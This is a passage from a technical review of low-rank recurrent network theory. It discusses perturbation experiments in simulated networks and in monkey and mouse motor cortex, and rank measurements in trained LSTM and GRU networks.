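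The gating populations are harder to separate in the auditory recordings. Neurons in both populations responded to mixtures of the two features, so choosing neurons by their preferred stimulus would have mixed the populations. The change in a neuron's firing rate before the sound was a better guide to which population it belonged to because, at least in the model, this change reflects the input that controls the neuron's gain.

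In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of grouping directly. They fitted 20 networks to 355 neurons from three areas of the macaque brain, including mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another act. They then silenced units in the networks and measured how well a classifier could identify the task condition from the activity.

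In every area, silencing as few as five inhibitory units impaired the classifier more than silencing five excitatory units. Differences between excitatory mirror and non-mirror units were smaller. In two motor areas, silencing non-mirror units impaired decoding of the monkey's own actions more than silencing mirror units did, but the difference was significant only when at least 8 units were silenced in one area and at least 20 in the other. In a parietal area, silencing mirror units impaired decoding of others' actions more than silencing non-mirror units did, when at least 16 units were silenced. The inhibitory units also had more connections and more central positions in the fitted networks, while mirror and non-mirror units did not differ significantly in either respect.

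The large effect of silencing inhibitory units may partly come from the method. The model's rates follow a sigmoid function, which is always positive, so setting a unit to zero removes its steady output as well as its task-related signal. Removing steady inhibition could shift the activity of every unit that received it.

### Where silencing predictions fail

Redundancy can hide a group's contribution. In the network with λ = 1.2, suppose two groups each contribute 0.15 to λ. The memory survives if either group is silenced, which leaves λ at 1.05, but not if both are, which leaves it at 0.9. An experiment that silences only one group at a time will miss this redundancy, because the effect appears only when the groups are silenced together.

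By contrast, a small loss of feedback can end persistent activity in a loop that has barely enough to sustain it. *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum* (2026) describes a cluster of model units that, with reduced inhibitory weights, stayed active for more than 10 seconds after a one-second input. Cutting excitatory weights by 60% in 10% of the units largely abolished this activity. If all units contributed equally, this cut would remove about 6% of the excitatory feedback, which would shorten the time constant of a loop with λ = 0.99 from 100τ to about 14τ.

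A shift in the operating point is harder to predict because the silenced units may be outside the loop. Barbosa and colleagues built a two-area model in which a prefrontal network stores the context and sends it to an auditory network. Disconnecting the two areas left the auditory network's own weights intact but removed the input that set its gains. The network still represented both stimuli, but it no longer selected the relevant one.

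In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms. In one network they examined closely, the same weights had an unstable oscillation at 27.7 Hz around one set of average rates and at 34.4 Hz around another. Silencing that moves the average rates, and with them the operating point, could therefore change the rhythm even if the silenced units do not oscillate. To detect such a shift, one can measure the running units' slopes again after silencing. If λ′ predicts the result with the new slopes but not with the old ones, the operating point has moved.

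The value at which silenced units are held matters for the same reason. Yamaguti and Nakamura compared setting units to zero with freezing them at their average rate for the current rhythm. Freezing the slowest 10% of units preserved a median of 96% of the fastest rhythm's power, while freezing the fastest 10% preserved essentially none. By this test, the fast units generate the rhythm and the slow ones contribute little. But setting the slow units to zero also weakened the fast rhythms, because it removed the steady activity that keeps the network at the right operating point.

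Freezing units can also give misleading results. In the memory network, if we freeze the units that carry 30% of the overlap at their rates in the positive pattern, they supply a constant drive of 0.24 and the remaining loop still settles at κ = 0.79. The units therefore look unnecessary, but the network can no longer hold the negative pattern. If we freeze them at their average over both patterns, which is zero, the memory disappears. A report of a silencing experiment should therefore state the value used and the trials over which it was averaged.

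Silencing can also remove information directly from the readout. *FlyHack* describes silencing the T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion, in models of the fly's visual system. The score on eight test clips fell to 2 or below in 40 of 50 models. But these cells also make up 8 of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads, so, as *FlyHack* notes, the drop could come from the loss of recurrent activity, the missing decoder inputs or both. In a simulation, one can separate these effects by silencing the units inside the network while feeding the decoder their normal activity.

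Finally, the group may be too large for an estimate based on the intact network's slopes. If the silenced units supplied a drive D to the loop, the first-order estimate of the fall in κ is D/(1 − λ′), where λ′ is calculated from those slopes. The table applies this estimate to the 100-unit memory network, where κ starts at 0.79.

| Share of the overlap silenced | First-order estimate of κ | Actual κ |
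|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0 |

The estimate is accurate for small groups but does not predict the collapse that happens once the group carries more than a sixth of the overlap. The estimate can be checked by silencing the group in stages and recalculating the resting state and the slopes each time. If the staged result differs much from the one-step estimate, only the staged result is worth using.

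## What stimulation experiments in the brain show

In a living brain, researchers cannot measure all the connection weights or set the state of every neuron, as they can in a simulated network, and they record only a small sample of the neurons. They can still test a central prediction of low-rank theory, that even a large disturbance should fade quickly if it misses the few directions the circuit reads. The most direct test so far comes from motor cortex, which helps plan and control movement. The prediction held up well there, but the directions that mattered were not the ones in which the neurons were most active.

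### Three hypotheses about motor cortex

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) compare three accounts of how motor cortex produces a reach. All three are consistent with the low-dimensional activity seen in ordinary recordings, but they predict different responses to stimulation.

| Hypothesis | What shapes the activity | Predicted response to stimulation |
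|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional reservoir | The circuit can generate many patterns, and a simple task uses only a few of them | Complex and long-lasting for almost any push |
| Low-dimensional subspace | The state along a few directions determines what happens next | Long-lasting if the push changes the state along those directions, otherwise brief |
| Externally set path | Other brain areas steer the activity along a fixed trajectory | Brief for every push |

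Low-rank weights are sufficient for the second hypothesis but not necessary. The hypothesis requires only that the current readings along a few directions determine the later readings along those directions. For a linear network without a leak, with weight matrix W and those directions as the rows of a matrix C, the condition is CW = BC for some small square matrix B. One time step then turns the readings Cx into BCx. Low-rank weights satisfy this with the selection vectors as the rows of C and the overlap matrix as B. A full-rank matrix can satisfy it too, for example if its other components produce only patterns that C does not read.

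### A large push that disappeared

O'Shea and colleagues made excitatory neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of two macaques sensitive to light. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue and then reached. On some trials, a 200 ms pulse of light arrived before the target appeared, during the wait, around the cue or around the start of the movement. The researchers combined many sessions to get recordings from between 205 and 246 neurons for each of four stimulation sites.

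The light moved the activity farther than the distance between any two states that occurred without stimulation. The part of this displacement within the space of the 16 to 18 leading principal components of ordinary activity was larger than a push in a random direction would produce. But the displacement decayed rapidly once the light went off, and the reaches did not change. The only effect on behaviour was a slightly slower reaction when the light was delivered to premotor cortex at the same moment as the cue.

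The light also shifted the activity by about the same amount for every reach direction, so the differences between reaches stayed intact.

These results are evidence against the reservoir hypothesis. In a simulated reservoir network, random perturbations of the excitatory units had long-lasting effects that looked nothing like the recordings. O'Shea and colleagues made this comparison with only one representative network, so it does not rule out every reservoir. The other two hypotheses both allow the fast decay.

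### High activity in directions that drive nothing

The fast decay was still unexpected under the subspace hypothesis. O'Shea and colleagues had fitted a low-dimensional linear model to the trials without stimulation. The model captured the slow dynamics of reaching and predicted that the displacement would fade just as slowly.

One of the rank-one networks from earlier, with λ = 0.9, s = 10 and an angle of 85 degrees between m and n, shows how a good fit can lead to this error. If its ordinary activity starts along m and the network receives no further input, the activity stays along m and fades with time constant 10τ. A model whose selection vector points along m, with the same overlap, reproduces that activity exactly. But a push to the true network along a direction 5 degrees from m and orthogonal to n fades with time constant τ, because the recurrent input depends only on activity along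 n. The fitted model predicts that more than 99% of the push will last ten times as long.

O'Shea and colleagues therefore distinguish two spaces. The task activity space, found by principal component analysis, contains the directions in which activity varies most during the task. The task dynamics space contains the directions whose state determines later activity. The two spaces may coincide in a network with a normal weight matrix, but they can differ greatly in a non-normal network.

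The linear model reproduced both the slow reaching activity and the fast decay when stimulated trials were included in the fit. But when the researchers shuffled how much stimulation each neuron received, the model again predicted slow decay. The model had captured the fast decay only for one particular pattern of stimulation, and it doesn't explain why the cortex's response to that pattern would decay quickly.

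Their second model offers an explanation. It has 1,500 to 2,500 units, each either excitatory or inhibitory, and excitation and inhibition are balanced. The researchers chose a random subspace with one-hundredth as many dimensions as units and required that current activity in this subspace determine later activity there. They then adjusted the weights until activity in the subspace reproduced the recordings made without stimulation. To imitate the light, they gave random positive inputs to some of the excitatory units. These inputs displaced the model's activity by a large amount, and the displacement overlapped strongly with the task activity space and decayed quickly, as in the monkeys.

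In this model, exciting only the excitatory units unbalances the network, and the weights turn the imbalance into a joint rise in excitatory and inhibitory activity, as in the two-unit network described earlier. The rise fades quickly because excitation and inhibition then cancel. Ordinary inputs produce the same joint rise, so it accounts for part of the variance in activity during the task even though its effects are short-lived.

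The rest of the push is essentially random, so very little of it enters the task dynamics space. With K dimensions in that space and N units, the expected share of the random part's length that lies in the space is √(K/N), or a tenth here.

The fast decay is the more convincing part of this agreement, because O'Shea and colleagues fitted the weights without using stimulated trials. They did use stimulated trials to fit the mapping from model units to recorded neurons, which they then tested on held-out combinations of reach direction and timing. This was an easy test, because the light had nearly the same effect in every combination. They also placed the subspace at random, which makes it almost orthogonal to the joint rise from the start. The model shows that this arrangement can account for the data, but the subspace's orientation in real cortex could have another cause.

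### Electrical stimulation reached the task dynamics

The subspace hypothesis and an externally set path both predict that a push outside the subspace will fade quickly, so seeing it fade doesn't favor either one. O'Shea and colleagues needed a push that changed the state inside the subspace, and they reasoned that one that altered the movement probably did. They trained two more macaques on the same task and passed trains of electrical pulses through an electrode, usually for 200 ms, while recording from nearby neurons. In some sessions, mainly those in primary motor cortex, stimulation during a reach visibly deflected the hand.

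The electrical pulses shifted the activity much as the light had. In many sessions they also pulled the states for different reaches towards a common point, and this contraction persisted for hundreds of milliseconds after the pulses ended. Across 12 sessions of stimulation in primary motor cortex, one of which used light, hand velocity changed more in sessions with stronger contraction (R² = 0.63). The size of the overall shift did not predict the change in movement. In premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and movement was weaker and not significant.

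The researchers then used the excitatory-inhibitory model, again fitted only to trials without stimulation, to forecast the recovery. They subtracted the ordinary activity and the common shift from the recordings, took the remainder in the last 10 ms of stimulation as the starting state, and ran the model forward for 200 ms. In most of the data sets, the forecast correlated strongly with the recorded recovery. It also did better than the forecast from a version of the model with the same time constants assigned to the wrong directions.

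This is the kind of held-out test recommended for fitted models, but its conditions favoured the model. The starting state came from the stimulated trials, so the model had to predict only how the disturbance would develop. A contraction also shrinks differences between ordinary reaches, so the disturbance probably lay mostly within the span of activity used for the fit.

The long recovery is still hard to explain if other areas simply hold the cortex to a fixed path, but it does not show that the weights within motor cortex produce the recovery alone. Motor cortex exchanges signals with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and O'Shea and colleagues suggest that the electrical pulses may have activated fibres arriving from there. The dynamics they describe probably arise from the whole loop between motor cortex and thalamus.

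### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Experiments on mice show that what happens to a perturbation can depend strongly on connections outside the perturbed area. In one common task, a mouse feels the position of a pole with its whiskers, waits for a second or more, and licks left or right for water. During the wait, many neurons in a premotor area known as ALM fire at different rates before left and right licks, a difference neuroscientists call selectivity.

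In experiments published in 2016, neuroscientists used light to silence ALM briefly during the wait. The activity that guides the coming lick returned quickly when they silenced one hemisphere, but when they silenced both, selectivity did not recover and the mice licked more or less at random. Even then, activity on an individual trial still predicted which way the mouse would lick. The network could apparently still settle on a choice, but it had lost the memory of the correct one.

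If silencing puts the hemisphere into the same state before left and right licks, local feedback cannot explain the recovery, because its weights have no difference left to amplify. The missing information came from the other hemisphere. When the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan on its own, but neither could correct the other.

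Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres at once and found that recovery from silencing one hemisphere varied between mice. Selectivity at the end of the wait averaged 2.24 spikes per second after silencing and 2.87 without it. The share of correct licks fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its selectivity while the other was silent, and these mice recovered best. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also abolished selectivity in the right, and afterwards neither side recovered.

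In these one-sided cases the left hemisphere always led, probably because the mice felt the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the asymmetry shifted towards the right hemisphere. The same silencing can therefore be harmless or have a lasting effect, depending on how an animal learned the task. A model fitted to only one hemisphere could not predict this difference.

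Chen and colleagues also inferred that one hemisphere's influence on the other depends on its current state, so a healthy hemisphere can help the other, while a silenced one does it little harm. A linear model with fixed weights cannot reproduce this dependence, but a nonlinear low-rank network could in principle, because its effective connectivity changes with its state.

The mouse results also complicate the idea that disturbances last longest in the directions a circuit reads. In the 2016 results, the activity that mattered for the coming movement recovered fastest. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* (2021) predicts this pattern from a loop between thalamus and cortex that corrects only errors that would alter the movement. In low-rank terms, such a loop reads the important directions and returns negative feedback, like the noise-reducing loop in the oblique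 networks. A brief response can therefore mean either that the circuit does not read the disturbed direction or that it actively corrects the disturbance.

### Weakly tuned directions that flip a choice

In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025), Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues fitted an explicitly low-rank model to 7,884 ALM neurons recorded over many sessions from 28 mice, with a separate network for each hemisphere. The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and licked to the corresponding side.

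The weights have the form J = UAUᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions in the space of firing rates, and the small matrix A describes how activity along each direction drives activity along the others. Three of the directions correspond to the tone, the choice and the lick. The rest, called residual directions, have little or no tuning to the task.

A model with only the three task directions reproduced nearly 90% of the variance in the average activity, but only by rotating those directions about 80 degrees from the ones measured in the data. Using 12 directions in total raised the explained variance only to 97%, but brought the task directions much closer to the measured ones. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues used a 10-dimensional model for most of their analysis.

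They then gave the model 100 ms pushes at different times during the wait:

- **Along the choice direction:** the disturbance usually faded and the choice stayed the same, although pushes late in the wait were more effective.
- **Along a few of the residual directions:** sufficiently strong pushes flipped the choice, even though each of these directions accounted for only 1–4% of the variance.
- **Outside all the modelled directions:** random pushes of similar strength had no effect on the choice.

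Perturbing individual units showed the same contrast. Stimulating the 20 to 30 units with the largest weights in an influential residual direction flipped the choice, even though their firing rates differed by only about 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials. The firing rates of the units most tuned to choice differed by about 15 spikes per second, but perturbing those units reduced the model's selectivity only while the perturbation lasted.

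The explanation is again transient growth. Activity along certain residual directions feeds into the choice direction and grows before the network settles into one of two stable states. A push along the choice direction doesn't change the residual activity that drives the choice, so this activity restores the original choice. Later in the wait, the network is closer to its final state and has less time to restore the choice.

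All of these pushes were simulated. The third result follows almost directly from the form of the weights, since J responds only to activity along the columns of U. It is therefore no evidence that a mouse would ignore such a push. The first two results depend on the fit, which used limited data. The researchers fitted the model to average activity on correct left and right trials, and five principal components captured more than 95% of its variance. Much of the model's response to activity in other directions could therefore come from the fitting procedure. The results held for different starting weights, for both hemispheres and for models with 9 to 13 dimensions, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one fit, but all the fits could share a bias.

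Qian and colleagues showed that recording only some of the neurons in a transiently amplifying circuit tends to make it look like one that sustains its own activity. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found strong transient amplification despite this bias, and argue that their model therefore has roughly the right number of dimensions.

In recordings from trials in which the signal to lick came 0.6 seconds late, activity along the choice direction had already levelled off by the usual time of the signal, as the model predicted. This supports the two stable states but does not test how activity responds to a perturbation.

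*Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* (2023) analyses recordings from ALM in living mice, together with experiments that used light to stimulate selected neurons. The recordings suggested that choice signals pass through a sequence of directions and grow along the way. Early directions carried little selectivity but were predicted to influence behaviour strongly, while late directions were more selective but were predicted to have less influence. When the experimenters stimulated neurons in patterns that engaged the early directions, activity followed along the later ones and the mice's choices shifted as predicted. So weakly tuned activity can at least bias an animal's choices. The reliable flips and the complete lack of response outside ten dimensions have still been shown only in a model.

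### Finding the directions that matter

The monkey experiments support the part of the theory that concerns readings. A perturbation larger than any difference between ordinary states left the reach unchanged, while a smaller distortion of the relevant activity was accompanied by a change in movement. The experiments do not show that cortical weights have low rank, because nobody measured the weights, and activity along a few directions can determine its own future in a full-rank circuit too. A high effective rank in a wiring diagram would therefore not refute the prediction.

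Ordinary activity is not a reliable guide to those directions. In the monkeys, the strongest principal components included a joint rise in activity that faded quickly. In the mouse model, the direction that best predicted the upcoming choice had little effect on it. An experimenter who chose a stimulation target by either criterion could easily and mistakenly conclude that the circuit was robust to perturbation in general.

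The relevant directions may also change with the task. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded from the primary motor cortex of macaques that had to match a changing target force. Although the task had only one external degree of freedom, the activity moved between many dimensions, far more than researchers usually assume. Motor cortex might use a separate low-dimensional subspace for each skill, as O'Shea and colleagues suggest for different tasks. But activity in a reservoir would also occupy more dimensions as the task became more demanding, so the reaching experiments don't settle what the whole circuit can do. Zheng, Wang and Cui (2025) report in *Continuous sensorimotor transformation enhances robustness of neural dynamics to perturbation* that how well macaque motor cortex withstands electrical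 stimulation depends on what the task requires. Stimulation that has no effect during a simple reach could therefore have one during another movement.

A better way to choose targets is to calculate their predicted effect with a model that has already passed tests on held-out perturbations. Sourmpis and colleagues did this with their biologically constrained networks. They calculated how a small change in each neuron's activity would alter the later movement, then briefly stimulated the few dozen neurons with the largest predicted effect. They tested this only in a simulated mouse, where it changed the movement as intended. In a real mouse, the natural control would be to stimulate the same number of neurons chosen for their tuning.

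## Rank measurements in trained LSTM and GRU networks

Engineers mostly use recurrent networks with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each unit's memory to keep, update or pass on. The standard designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Reported ranks for these networks vary widely. One LSTM with 256 units per layer kept its accuracy when researchers reduced the weight changes from training to rank 10, while another of the same size had an effective rank of 244. These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different matrices and use different measures.

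An LSTM unit has a cell state c, which holds its memory, and an output h, which the other units receive:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The forget gate f, input gate i, output gate o and candidate memory g each depend on the current external input and on hₜ₋₁, and each has its own N-by-N recurrent matrix. An LSTM therefore has four recurrent matrices, while a GRU has three, for its reset gate, update gate and candidate state.

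### Several matrices, several answers

We can compute a rank for each matrix separately, or average their lists of singular values and compute one rank from the average. We can also stack them into one matrix, which has 4N rows and N columns for an LSTM. The table shows how the participation ratio depends on this choice in four invented LSTMs with four units each.

| Recurrent weights | Each matrix separately | Averaged singular values | Stacked |
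|---|---|---|---|
| All four matrices read unit 1, with strength 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each matrix reads a different unit, with strength 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, but one matrix has strength 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| One matrix reads all four units, the others only unit 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Only the rank of the stacked matrices distinguishes the first network from the second. It counts the independent directions of h that the matrices together depend on, which is more relevant to how a perturbation spreads. A perturbation to h that is orthogonal to all of these directions leaves every gate unchanged at the next step, although a perturbation to the cell state can persist through the forget gate whatever these matrices contain. The third network shows that one matrix with large weights can hide the others in the stack. Scaling the matrices to equal norm before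 stacking avoids this.

Stacking also changes the rank we should expect by chance. The 99% energy rank is about 197 for a random 256 × 256 matrix and about 247 for a stack of four such matrices. The stack's rank is higher because its smallest singular value is about a third of its largest, whereas a square random matrix has many singular values near zero. A rank of 240 could therefore be above chance for a single gate but below chance for a stack.

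### An LSTM trained on film reviews

Schuessler and colleagues had found that training plain recurrent networks adds a low-rank change to the full-rank initial weights, and they tested whether the same holds for an LSTM. They trained a two-layer network with 256 units per layer to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used 6,920 sentences for training and 872 for validation, with about 20 words per sentence. They represented each word as a list of 100 numbers from an existing language resource and kept these numbers fixed during training.

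The gate matrices were stacked, and three stacks were truncated at once: the recurrent weights of both layers and the weights from the first layer to the second. When the initial weights W₀ were kept and only the change ΔW was truncated, rank 10 was enough to reach the final accuracy. When the whole matrices were truncated, more than half of the 256 ranks were needed to get close to that accuracy.

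The initial weights explain much of this gap. They were uniform random numbers between −1/16 and 1/16, so the singular values of each initial stack ran from about 0.58 to 1.73. None is small, so truncating the whole matrix removes many sizeable terms. Shuffling W₀, as in the plain networks, would show how much the trained network depends on those particular random terms.

The experiment is good evidence that the learned changes had a low functional rank on this task, but the task is fairly easy because the output is a single choice between two labels. The first layer's input weights, the biases and the readout also kept their trained values, so the network may classify many sentences correctly even without the learned changes to the truncated matrices. The accuracy at rank 10 therefore needs to be compared with that at rank zero.

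The low rank also depended on slow training. Schuessler and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01/N, or about 0.00004. At higher learning rates, training was less smooth, and the weight changes replaced the initial weights and had a much higher effective rank. Schuessler and colleagues warn that other training choices, such as a penalty on large weights, could also affect this result.

### Stacked ranks in a working-memory task

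Gu and colleagues measured the rank of the whole trained matrices, including the initial weights. Their GRUs and LSTMs received a starting angle and then a changing rotation speed for 256 time steps, and had to report the current angle throughout. The table compares the 99% energy ranks of the stacked weights, averaged over five training runs, with the values expected for random stacks of the same shape.

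| Units | LSTM, trained | LSTM, random | GRU, trained | GRU, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 61 |
| 128 | 122 | 124 | 121 | 122 |
| 256 | 244 | 247 | 240 | 245 |

The GRU values are for units with the usual hyperbolic tangent, and versions with ReLU units differed by at most one. The trained values are close to those of random weights, so they are weak evidence for Gu and colleagues' conclusion that these networks use nearly all of their available dimensions. If training had added a few strong components that held a fifth of the total energy, the 99% energy rank of the 256-unit LSTM would have fallen only from 247 to about 245. The measured value of 244 is compatible with a low-rank component that holds more than a quarter of the energy.

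Gu and colleagues also computed the rank of each gate matrix separately and found that it, too, was close to the number of units, though they show these values only in a plot. If the separate ranks are near 240 for 256 units, they are well above the 197 expected by chance, which would mean that training made each gate's singular values more equal.

The networks with divisive normalisation had a rank of only 35 to 38 at 256 units. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to how division scales the weight updates during training, but some of it probably existed before training. The weights of the divisive networks are all positive and nearly equal at that point, so a single pattern holds more than 90% of their energy. The GRU and LSTM weights start as random numbers centred on zero. A fair comparison would measure the rank of ΔW, the change in the weights during training, in both groups.

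The memory networks were trained with a learning rate of 0.005, 128 times the rate for the film-review LSTM. Both studies used the Adam optimiser, which usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. A weight in the 256-unit memory networks could therefore change by its typical initial size in about 13 steps, compared with more than 900 in the film-review network. The learned changes in the memory networks may be both large and high-rank, but the published ranks can't confirm this. There are no rank values for the other task, remembering a direction through a delay, because the GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn it.

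### Singular values in recurrent controllers

*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (Tumma, Lechner et al., 2023) compared the singular values of LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), in which a gate mixes the outputs of two plain networks. The networks had 64 units and learned to imitate expert agents in two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

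Each full-rank gate matrix started as a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all exactly 1. Its 99% energy rank was 64 at the start, as was that of a stack of gates, so any lower value must come from training. In the trained Seaquest networks, the largest singular value stayed much closer to 1 in CfCs than in LSTMs. Training therefore strengthened some directions in the LSTMs considerably, but we can't determine how many from the largest singular value alone. Tumma and colleagues plot the full lists of singular values only as averages over the gates, so their plots can't show whether the gates respond to the same directions.

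They also trained versions whose recurrent matrices were products of two thin matrices, with rank 1, 5, 16 or 27. The singular values fell off faster in the lower-rank versions, but the construction guarantees this.

Tumma and colleagues used singular values to estimate how a network responds to a perturbation. If a perturbation to the hidden state h has length 1 and a random direction, its average squared length after one pass through a matrix is the sum of the matrix's squared singular values divided by N, the dimension of h (here 64). At initialisation this is 1 for a full-rank matrix and 1/64 for a rank-one matrix. The calculation is correct for one matrix and one step, but it ignores the gates and the cell state. Lowering the rank also shortened the network's memory. The largest eigenvalue of an orthogonal matrix truncated to rank r has magnitude about √(r/N), which is 0.5 at rank 16,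 so the effects of rank and shorter memory are hard to separate.

In these controllers ΔW was larger than W₀, the opposite of what Schuessler and colleagues found. Tumma and colleagues take this as evidence of higher-rank changes, but they measured only the size of ΔW, so its rank is still unknown. Even a rank-one change can be larger than W₀. For example, an orthogonal 64-by-64 W₀ has size 8, and a rank-one change with a singular value of 9 has size 9.

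### Compression by low-rank factors

Engineers look for low rank in LSTMs because it can make the networks smaller. A rank-r matrix with N rows and columns can be stored as two thin matrices with 2Nr numbers in total, which saves space if r is below N/2. If the four gate matrices are stacked and factored together, the limit rises to 0.8N because the gates share their selection vectors.

Winata and colleagues proposed factorising whole LSTM matrices in 2019. This worked poorly on the film-review LSTM without retraining. Rank 128 was not quite enough, and each stack would still need 63% of its original storage at that rank. Schuessler and colleagues suggest storing only the truncated weight change and regenerating the initial weights from the random number generator's seed. At rank 10, this takes about 5% of the original storage.

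According to Tumma and colleagues, the most effective methods usually approximate the full matrices during or after training. If training continues after the approximation, the remaining weights can adapt to compensate. Good performance then shows that a low-rank solution exists, but not that the original network used one.

Networks trained at low rank from the start have the same limitation. The table gives the rewards of the LSTM and GRU controllers as a fraction of the expert's. For the rows marked "altered", Tumma and colleagues randomly changed some of the images, for example by blurring or darkening them.

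| Task | LSTM, rank 1 | LSTM, full rank | GRU, rank 1 | GRU, full rank | No recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Seaquest, altered | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Alien | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Alien, altered | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Rank-one matrices usually performed about as well as full-rank ones, with one large exception, the GRU on altered Alien images. This doesn't mean that the full-rank controllers had low-rank weights. The tasks may also require little memory, since a network without a recurrent layer earned 90% of the expert's reward on HalfCheetah.

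Gu and colleagues' divisive networks show more clearly that the same task and type of network can produce very different ranks, depending on how the weights are parameterized. Networks with 128 units and no limit on rank had a 99% energy rank of 23 to 24 after training on the rotation task. When the weights were products of thin matrices with a maximum rank of 8 to 32, the networks ended with a rank of about 4 and performed almost as well. Someone who saw only the result for the factored weights could easily underestimate the rank of the unrestricted networks.

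### The missing measurement for language models

None of these networks comes close in size to a modern language model, and none generates text. The results therefore say little about larger gated language models such as the xLSTM family, which extends the LSTM design. (Some xLSTM layers, called mLSTM, have no matrix from h to the gates, so this kind of measurement applies only to the others.)

Extrapolating from the film-review network to language models would be risky. The theory of low-rank learning relies on a task with few inputs and outputs, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words. The learned changes might still have low rank, but the theory gives no strong reason to expect it.

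Researchers need to measure how a model's error in predicting the next word changes with the rank of ΔW, keeping the initial weights W₀ and not retraining. The measurements should start at rank zero and cover the gate matrices both separately and stacked together. Repeating them on the whole matrix W would show how much of the apparent rank comes from the initial weights. The test takes little compute for anyone who has kept the initial weights or their seed.

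## How gates change which perturbations spread

In a gated network, the gates rescale the recurrent weights at every step by amounts that depend on the current input and state, so the same perturbation can fade during one sentence and persist during another. We therefore couldn't predict which perturbations spread from the weights alone, even if every recurrent matrix had low rank. To track a perturbation, we need the local Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the state at one step to the resulting change at the next.

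### The GRU's local Jacobian

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, use a form of the GRU that in this notation becomes

zₜ = σ(Wᶻhₜ₋₁ + Iᶻₜ)

rₜ = σ(Wʳhₜ₋₁ + Iʳₜ)

yₜ = Wʰ(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + Iʰₜ

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ φ(yₜ)

The superscripts are labels, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, φ is the hyperbolic tangent, and each I stands for the external input plus a constant. The update gate z sets how much of its old state each unit keeps. The reset gate r sets how much of each unit's state enters the new candidate value φ(y). (Many descriptions of the GRU swap z and 1 − z.)

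A small change in hₜ₋₁ reaches hₜ by four routes. The unit carries part of the change over directly, the change alters the candidate value, and it also shifts each of the two gates. The product rule adds up these routes:

Lₜ = diag(zₜ) + diag((1 − zₜ) ⊙ φ′(yₜ)) Wʰ [diag(rₜ) + diag(hₜ₋₁ ⊙ r′ₜ) Wʳ] + diag((hₜ₋₁ − φ(yₜ)) ⊙ z′ₜ) Wᶻ

Here diag(v) is the diagonal matrix with the vector v on its diagonal, and primes denote derivatives. The first term is the carry-over. In the second term, the update gate and the derivative of φ scale the rows of the candidate weights, while the reset gate scales their columns. The terms with r′ and z′ arise because the gates depend on the state.

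These last terms are often small. The slope of a gate is z(1 − z), which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.01 when the gate is at 0.99, so a nearly open or nearly closed gate barely changes under a small perturbation. The update gate's term also vanishes at any resting state, because h equals φ(y) there. The update gate therefore affects how fast a GRU reaches a resting state, but not where its resting states are.

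### Low-rank weights along changing directions

Suppose that the candidate weights have rank one, Wʰ = m nᵀ/N, and the update gate's weights have rank one too. At every step the Jacobian is then a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank two at most. (The reset gate's weights don't add to the rank, since their effect has to pass through m.) For the candidate weights, the effective output and selection vectors are

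output: (1 − zₜ) ⊙ φ′(yₜ) ⊙ m

selection: rₜ ⊙ n + (Wʳ)ᵀ(hₜ₋₁ ⊙ r′ₜ ⊙ n)

Both change direction as the gates change. A plain network's selection vector also changes direction when units saturate, but the input has to change the units' states to cause this. In a GRU, an input can close a reset gate without changing the state.

A second complication is that the carry-over differs from unit to unit, so a push that is unread at first can be read later. Suppose n = (1, −1), the push is (1, 1) and the update gates are constant at 0.9 and 0.5. The reading starts at zero, but after one step the push is (0.9, 0.5) and its reading is 0.2. To stay unread under constant gates, a push must be orthogonal to n, z ⊙ n, z ⊙ z ⊙ n and so on. If all the gates have different values and n has no zero entries, no push meets all these conditions. A plain leaky network with linear units doesn't have this problem,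 because its leak shrinks the push equally in every unit.

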